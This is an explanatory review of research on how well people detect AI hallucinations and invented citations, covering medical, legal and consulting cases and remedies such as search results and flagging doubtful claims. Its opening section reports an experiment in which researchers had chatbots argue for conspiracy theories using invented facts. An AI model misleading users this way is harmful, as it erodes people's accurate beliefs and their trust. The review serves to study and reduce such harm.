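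The higher ratings don't show that people preferred the misleading model for its polish. The same model wrote both sides, and the researchers did not vary its style. Costello and colleagues point out that the participants already found the theories partly credible, so arguing against the theories meant challenging their judgement. Any invented facts in the case for a conspiracy theory would also almost certainly have been new to participants, which may help explain the difference in new information.

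Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Nahar and colleagues, whose participants rated false answers lower. Nahar's participants judged the accuracy of answers, while Costello's discussed a subject they had chosen because they were unsure about it. In Costello's study, GPT-4o also mixed its false claims with a larger number of true ones. A typical conversation contained about 12 checkable claims relevant to the participant's belief, which is a lot to assess while chatting.

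Corrections worked well when they came immediately. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level, after the researchers revealed the deception and a model corrected the false claims. The participants knew by then that the model had misled them, so this result may not apply to a correction that a reader comes across weeks later. Readers of an ordinary fabrication may also never see a correction.

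In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in support of them by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for the theories increased that share by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and both increases narrowly missed statistical significance. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe, although nobody in the experiment published anything.

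People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. More educated people were slightly more resistant, and age and political views had no reliable effect.

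## Does knowing the subject protect a reader?

Knowing the subject helps readers spot false answers but doesn't reliably protect them. When experts and lay people judged the same health answers, the experts did better but still misjudged about a quarter of them. Knowledge helps least with invented sources, because nobody knows every paper or court case in a field. Consultants, lawyers and scientific reviewers have let through false references they could have looked up.

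### Medical experts and lay people

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared the two groups directly. They took 2,077 health questions from three existing collections and had GPT-3.5 write plausible but wrong answers to about three-quarters of them. Some of these answers contradicted medical facts, some contradicted themselves, and some did not address the question. One gave cold air as the main cause of pneumonia and included advice to eat less dairy.

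The researchers then hired 30 people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 people without one. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, an average of 2.4 minutes per answer. Each of the 500 answers in the sample went to three people from each group.

| Questions | Experts correct | Lay people correct | Experts' macro-F1 | Lay people's macro-F1 | GPT-4's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
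| Health topics | 81% | 67% | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Medicines | 73% | 58% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Questions sent to a US medical library | 59% | 51% | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

If the sample had the same mix of questions as the full collection, the experts were correct about 76% of the time and the lay people about 62%. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own, because someone who called every answer false would have been correct about 74% of the time.

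Macro-F1 deals with this problem by averaging two scores, one for false answers and one for sound ones. Each score combines the share of such answers that a judge found with how often the judge was right to apply that label. Someone who called every answer false would score only about 0.43, because they would find none of the sound ones. The experts did clearly better than that on all three sets. On the library questions, however, the lay people did no better than someone tossing a coin, who would score about 0.48. These questions averaged 42 words, compared with 7 or 8 for the others, and could involve personal circumstances. For example, an airport worker asked when it would be safe to return to work with shingles.

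The gap between the groups doesn't measure knowledge alone. The experts told Agarwal and colleagues that they found the errors by using their own knowledge and by looking things up on medical websites such as the NHS's. The published results don't separate the two, or show which kinds of error each group missed. The kind of error matters because a careful reader can notice that an answer contradicts itself without the medical knowledge needed to reject a false cause of pneumonia.

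The paper's agreement figures are also inconsistent. Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts' judgements and the intended labels. Kappa can't be higher than the plain rate of agreement, so the experts must have agreed with at least 83% of the labels, but the table shows agreement of only 59% to 81%. Either the two figures come from different sets of judgements or one of them is wrong.

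### Judging by apparent quality

People who can't easily check an answer often go by how good it seems. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 68% had come across hallucinations themselves. Of those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One participant checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear.

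Checking only the answers that look poor can seem to work better than it does. Suppose a reader gets 100 answers, 20 of which contain a fabrication. If 5 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80 look poor, the reader checks 15 answers, finds 5 fabrications and misses the other 15. Because the reader checks only poor-looking answers, every fabrication they find is in one, which can make it seem that answers with fabrications usually look poor.

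The survey has the same bias, since people can describe only the hallucinations they noticed. Another 14% of participants were unsure whether they had encountered any. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition when checking isn't feasible, although they warn that it can create unjustified confidence. Intuition may catch obvious nonsense, but it is less likely to catch a fluent and consistent fabrication.

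People may also check less than they claim. In the survey, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Some of those who said they always did also admitted accepting a chatbot's summaries uncritically. In the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked where the citations led for fewer than a tenth of the answers that included them.

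Even people whose task is to find errors can fall back on judging answers by their appearance. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied this within their own team of six communication researchers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. One researcher put 23 questions to each of four chatbots and removed the chatbots' names from the 92 answers. Three others evaluated the answers, and two analysed the evaluations. The first 10 questions were about public events, the next 7 were about everyday problems, and the last 6 were designed to mislead. One of the misleading questions was about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place. Gemini described its outcomes anyway and cited credible sources that did not mention the summit.

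The evaluators tended to reward longer answers and answers with more references, even when the references were poor. One complained that an answer was too brief, although the analysts considered it clear and complete. Evaluators often confused correctness with depth, and they disagreed widely. For the relevance of one answer about a train journey, one evaluator gave the lowest possible score, another gave the middle score and the third gave the highest.

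Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, which let well-formed wrong answers pass. The study can't establish that this reliance increased, because the researchers changed both the questions and the rating form in each round and had to leave out the first round's citation ratings after a mistake in pasting the citations. They also acknowledge that the group was small and specialised. The evaluators were not experts in most of the subjects, so the study reveals little about the value of subject knowledge. It does show that people can miss errors even when they know they should look for them.

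Some knowledge of the subject may not protect a reader. Most participants in the Radboud study missed the chatbot's errors, even though they had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*. Experts who notice errors may still think fairly well of an answer, as the life cycle assessment practitioners often did.

### Recognising a source and looking it up

Subject knowledge protects a reader best when a false claim contradicts something they already know. An invented paper or court case usually doesn't. The reader hasn't heard of it, but that doesn't show it is invented, since there are many real ones they haven't heard of.

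Suppose 10% of the cases a chatbot cites are invented, and a lawyer recognises 30% of the real ones. Out of 100 cases, the lawyer would fail to recognise 63 real ones and all 10 invented ones. An unfamiliar case would then have a 14% chance of being invented, barely above the 10% chance for any case on the list. If the lawyer recognised 90% of the real cases, only 9 of them would be unfamiliar, and the chance would rise to 53%. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning only to someone who knows almost all the real cases in the area. Specialists probably come closest to this with the best-known sources, which models are least likely to get wrong.

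Looking up a title takes little expertise, so a lay reader who searches for a case can catch a fabrication that a lawyer who doesn't search would miss. Expertise matters more once the reader has found a real source and has to judge whether it supports the claim.

Experts can miss false references during peer review. Fortune (2026) reported hundreds of AI-hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Three or more reviewers had assessed each paper. Some citations had made-up authors, titles or journals. Others were real references with altered details, such as a first name guessed from an author's initials. The reviewers presumably knew the field well, but their main task was to judge the research, and we don't know how many references they looked up or how many other false ones they caught.

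### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report about how companies use AI to serve customers. It later withdrew the report. Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed how they used AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*).

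GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked the KPMG report's 45 citations. Only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 pointed to a real source but had a paraphrased title or other false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. Most of the faulty citations are hallucinations but not wholly fabricated sources, because a determined reader could still find the page KPMG apparently meant.

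The claims were a more serious problem. GPTZero compared the 33 sources it could trace with the statements that cited them:

| Did the source support the claim? | Citations |
|---|---|
| Yes | 12 |
| Partly | 7 |
| No | 14 |

For example, KPMG described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents to analyse energy use in real time. The closest source, a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, did not mention AI agents. The source for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI at all. In a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human employees.

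General knowledge of AI or customer service would not have exposed many of these errors, because the claims were plausible. A reader would have needed to know what a particular company was doing, or to open the source. Several trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered the report before KPMG withdrew it. KPMG should have known the risk, since 66% of employees in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues, relied on AI output without verifying it.

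GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI research tool and that nobody checked the results. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the tool and the extent of AI involvement remain unconfirmed. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it benefits from publicising such errors, but the four organisations' objections don't depend on its software. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described invented citations and footnotes in several reports by PwC, another consulting firm.

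### Invented cases in court

The best-known record of fabrications in professional work is legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions. It mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a false citation. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). As of October, about two-thirds were from the United States (1,492 of 2,184; Vaquill, 2026), where court records are easier to search.

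The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classified 64% of the 100 entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. The entries include suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. If people without lawyers submitted about 3.6 times as many AI-assisted documents as lawyers did, the two groups would have the same rate of recorded incidents per document.

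Still, legal training has not prevented such mistakes. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court in England. The reference apparently came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A prosecutor would know how to look up a case, so this one probably didn't check the reference.

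The time a reader has can matter too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities. The judge fined two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.

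Answers from specialised legal software still need checking. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search for documents before answering.

The number of recorded cases has recently fallen. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in only about the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But courts may rule long after someone files a document. The Delaware brief, for instance, dated from the previous year. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or the remaining errors may be harder to find.

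The database can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't count fabrications that lawyers removed before filing or that nobody found. Suppose chatbots put invented cases into 10,000 draft documents. If lawyers caught 90% of them, 1,000 would reach the courts, and if judges or opponents found half of those, the database would gain 500 cases. It would also gain 500 if the chatbots were more reliable and the lawyers less careful, so that only 2,000 drafts contained invented cases, lawyers caught half of them, and judges or opponents again found half of the rest.

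## What helps people avoid trusting fabricated answers?

Checking an answer against outside sources is the best-supported remedy that researchers have tested. People who saw search results beside an answer rated false answers lower but did not lower their ratings of true ones. General disclaimers seem to do less, and a button for checking an answer helps only the people who press it. Software can also remove doubtful claims before anyone reads them, but readers then depend on how well the software finds those claims.

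### More doubt or better judgement

A useful remedy lowers belief in false content without lowering belief in true content. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Remedy | True claims believed | False claims believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Stern warning | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| "Trusted AI" badge | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Search results | 80% | 35% | 45 points |

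Of the three, only the search results help readers tell true claims from false ones. The warning just makes readers more doubtful, and the badge just makes them more trusting.

General doubt can still be worthwhile if believing false claims does enough harm. Suppose 90 of every 100 claims are true. With the warning, a reader rejects 13.5 more true claims (15% of 90) and only 1.5 more false ones (15% of 10). The warning is worthwhile only if believing a false claim does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

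Applying this test takes an experiment with both true and false answers, and several studies used only one kind.

A remedy can also work at one stage and fail at the next. In a literature review that the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026) announced in October, Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey argue that researchers often conflate scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it in a decision). Suppose 60% of readers doubt a false answer, half of those check it, and 80% of those who check find the error. Only 24% of readers then find it. Raising doubt to 80% would increase this to 32%, while getting every doubter to check would increase it to 48%.

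### Warnings and disclaimers

Many chatbots display a warning that their answers can contain mistakes. In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested a similar disclaimer on 508 people. Everyone read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also read that nobody knew what data the chatbot drew on and that its answers might be of poor quality.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (*p* = 0.114) or how credible they found its answers (*p* = 0.152). Both ratings were about 0.1 standard deviations lower with the disclaimer. The study was large enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in most cases. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data, but excluding them did not change the result.

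The chatbot's answers were all correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the disclaimer would have protected anyone from a false one. A good remedy should leave belief in correct answers unchanged, so the disclaimer's lack of effect here does not mean it failed. The result is compatible with the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which a warning lowered ratings of hallucinated answers but not of genuine ones.

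Disclaimers may also fail to make people check. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Reiss, Möller and Merten showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections. They independently varied the disclaimer, the cited sources, the topic and the truth of the answer. Neither disclaimers nor citations made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The topic and the truth of the answer did make a difference, and people were more likely to verify answers they already doubted, so they are least likely to check a fabrication when it is convincing. The experiment did not test whether people who chose to verify an answer would have found its errors.

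### A button for checking

A chatbot can make checking easier by offering to do it. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information. One false answer was that ginger may be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

The assistant was either more or less conversational. It also came with one of four verification options:

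- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that participants had to click before they could continue
- a button that they could click if they wished

These two factors gave eight groups of about 60 people each. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational assistant seems less like a machine, so people are less suspicious of it.

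The icon alone did not lower trust. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and nearly half did so when they had the choice. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, so the fairest evidence would come from comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button. Even that comparison would not show whether the button helped people tell false answers from true ones. All the answers were false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and a button that cast doubt on every answer would have looked just as effective as one that cast doubt only on false ones.

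### Search results

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used both true and false answers. For each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, they had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write a genuine answer, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. They checked the answers by hand, then used two of the models to confirm that the false answers did not agree with the genuine one.

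The researchers divided 560 people in the United States into three groups, and each person rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The control group saw only the questions and answers. The second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run the search themselves, using either a supplied query or one of their own, and upload a screenshot of the results.

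| Group | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Reader searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search helped readers tell genuine answers from minor hallucinations. The gap in ratings between the two grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 when the system supplied the search results and to 0.74 when readers searched for themselves. The two methods lowered ratings of false answers about equally, but only searching for oneself raised ratings of true ones. The quality of the results doesn't explain this difference, because about 91% of the searches in both groups returned at least one correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may distrust a system that supplies evidence for its own answers.

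Search did not solve the problem, though, because even in the two search groups, the average rating for minor hallucinations stayed above the midpoint of the scale. People who enjoy analytical thinking were better at spotting major hallucinations but not minor ones, although they were more confident about all their ratings.

Search results also lowered readers' ratings of the chatbot. The average score on a five-point scale covering competence, reliability, likeability, helpfulness and willingness to use it again fell from 3.55 without search results to 3.34 when results were supplied and 3.33 when readers searched for themselves. A developer who judged the feature only by user satisfaction might remove it.

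These conditions favoured searching because many web pages discuss common misconceptions, whereas a search for an invented paper may return nothing, or only similar papers. In five experiments on false news by Aslett and others (2024), which Yazan and colleagues cite, searching online even made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

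Nahar and colleagues required one group to search, but people normally decide for themselves whether to. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' own accounts.

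Most of the 199 people did the same thing for every question: 82 always opened ordinary web pages and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened a page (*p* = 0.92). People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to open one.

The researchers also analysed which factors were associated with choosing the right answer. This table shows their coefficients, converted to odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

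| Factor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72* | 0.69* |
| Thinking the question hard for a chatbot | 0.21* | 2.48* |
| Familiarity with AI and chatbots | 0.86 | 1.51* |
| Other AI sources opened | 1.70* | 1.12 |
| Other web pages opened | 0.87 | 1.08 |

Trusting the chatbot helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, while doubting its ability did the reverse. Familiarity with AI came closest to helping in both situations. People who were more familiar with AI answered better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. This doesn't prove that teaching people about AI would help, because participants rated their own familiarity and those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways.

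In Yazan and colleagues' study, opening other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, was associated with better answers mainly when the first chatbot was already right. It may have reassured people about correct answers more than it exposed wrong ones. Opening ordinary web pages showed no clear benefit, which seems to contradict Nahar and colleagues. But Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. Searching probably helps more when the right answer is easy to find than when a reader has to work out which of several pages fits the question.

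Checking may also work better before a reader starts to use a claim, because someone who later forgets that it came from a chatbot has little reason to go back and check it. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two experiments, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people chose a medication after reading standard information and an AI reply that contained milder or more serious hallucinations. The more serious ones changed how people understood a risk and made them more likely to confuse the AI's claims with what they had read elsewhere. This confusion was greatest for an invented explanation of how something worked. When people described their decisions aloud, those who had seen more serious hallucinations relied less on the original evidence.

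### Marking or hiding doubtful claims

Software can estimate which parts of an answer are doubtful and tell the reader, for example by putting the doubt into words. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by S. S. Y. Kim and others in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers and judge more accurately. However, Yazan and colleagues point out that people with the chatbot in that experiment still did worse than people without AI. Hedges also help only if they appear beside the errors, and most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected contained no hedges.

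Do and Geyer compared marking doubtful claims with hiding them. They recruited 148 IBM colleagues and gave each of them four short biographies written by ChatGPT, each with a link to the person's Wikipedia page. A language model had split each biography into about 34 separate claims. Human checkers had revised these claims and found 43% of them false. Each participant saw one of five versions of the biographies, then judged whether a further statement about the person was correct and rated the biography and the AI system.

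| Version | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Perceived correctness (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% | 56% |

Removing false details or making them vague (for example, changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s") significantly raised trust and perceived correctness compared with the other three versions. Ratings for relevance, conciseness, completeness and coherence did not differ significantly.

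Participants who saw the false parts highlighted judged only 66% of the statements correctly. This was surprisingly low, because the highlights matched the human labels, so rejecting every highlighted claim would have given the right answer for nearly all the statements. The result was significantly worse than with either hiding method, but not significantly worse than with the original text. Some participants may have misunderstood or ignored the highlights. The group also opened Wikipedia less often than the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

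The better scores when false parts were hidden don't show that people became better at judging. The statements they judged came from the original biographies, so after the researchers removed the false parts, a reader could usually answer correctly just by rejecting any statement that was missing from the text.

Participants' extra trust was deserved in one sense, because the text they read was more accurate. But people had found the errors, and the researchers had reviewed and corrected the vague versions by hand, whereas a product would have to rely on software. Suppose the software caught 70% of the false facts and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. An average biography in this experiment had about 14.75 false facts and 19.25 true ones. Removing everything flagged would eliminate about two true facts and leave about 4.4 false facts and 17.3 true ones, so about 20% of the remaining facts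 would still be false.

That is a large improvement on 43%, but readers would no longer see the most obvious mistakes, which might have warned them about the rest. If their trust rose as much as it did in the experiment, it could rise more than the accuracy justified. They might also trust the same model more when it runs without the filter. Training a model to decline uncertain questions can likewise keep fabrications from reaching readers.

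### Checking citations automatically

Adding citations to an answer helps readers only if somebody checks them. According to *Just Checking* (2025), Li and Aral found that citations raised trust in AI-generated content even when they were wrong or completely fabricated. Reiss and colleagues found that people were less likely to verify an answer if it cited a highly credible source.

Software could check references, but its value depends on what it checks. Testing whether a link works is the easiest check and the least useful, since most of the DOIs in GPT-4o's fabricated references on mental disorders led to real articles on other subjects. Comparing the title, authors and year with a bibliographic database would catch those references, but not real sources that don't support the claim, such as 14 of the 33 that GPTZero traced in the KPMG report. To catch these, the software has to find the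 relevant passage and compare it with the claim, which takes judgement and can go wrong.

Labels should describe what was checked. If a green tick means only that a cited publication exists, readers may think it means the claim is true. An experiment to test whether the tick improves readers' judgement or merely reassures them would need to include both true and false claims, some of each with supporting sources and some with irrelevant ones.

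### Advice for evaluators

People who compare chatbots, whether for a hospital, a newspaper or a benchmark, can be misled by polish in the same way as readers. They can reduce the risk by scoring facts and presentation separately and counting declined questions as an outcome of their own. In this invented example, two chatbots each receive 100 questions:

| Result | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
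| Right | 70 | 65 |
| Contains a fabrication | 25 | 5 |
| Declined | 5 | 30 |
| Presentation (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.0 |

An evaluator who averaged the percentage right with the presentation score (converted to a percentage) would give A 81 and B 72.5. A would score 8.5 points higher despite producing five times as many answers with fabrications.

With separate figures, each user can decide how much a fabrication matters. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a declined question 0 and a fabrication −*L*, A scores 70 − 25*L* and B scores 65 − 5*L*, so B is better when *L* is above 0.25. Most medical or legal users would probably set *L* far higher, while someone looking for short story ideas might set it at zero.

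Different people should score the facts and the presentation, because a good impression of one can affect the score for the other. The fact-checker can work from a plain list of claims and citations, without the answer's headings and confident tone, but needs access to the full answer in case a claim depends on context. For each citation, the checker should record whether the source exists, whether its details are right and whether it supports the claim. The first two checks require more patience than expertise, but the third may require a specialist.

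Completeness should be judged as a question of fact, although evaluators often treat it as a matter of presentation. Do and Geyer's participants did not rate biographies as significantly less complete after the researchers cut 43% of the facts. The participants knew almost nothing about the people described, so they could not know what a full account would contain.

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so evaluators may have to check a sample. They should choose it at random rather than pick answers that look suspicious. If a chatbot fabricates 5% of its citations, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones are all real is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Finding no fabrications among 60 citations is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 5%, but similar evidence for a rate below 1% requires about 300 citations with no fabrications. If one citation in an answer is fabricated, the others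 are more likely to be fabricated too, so evaluators should spread the sample over many answers.
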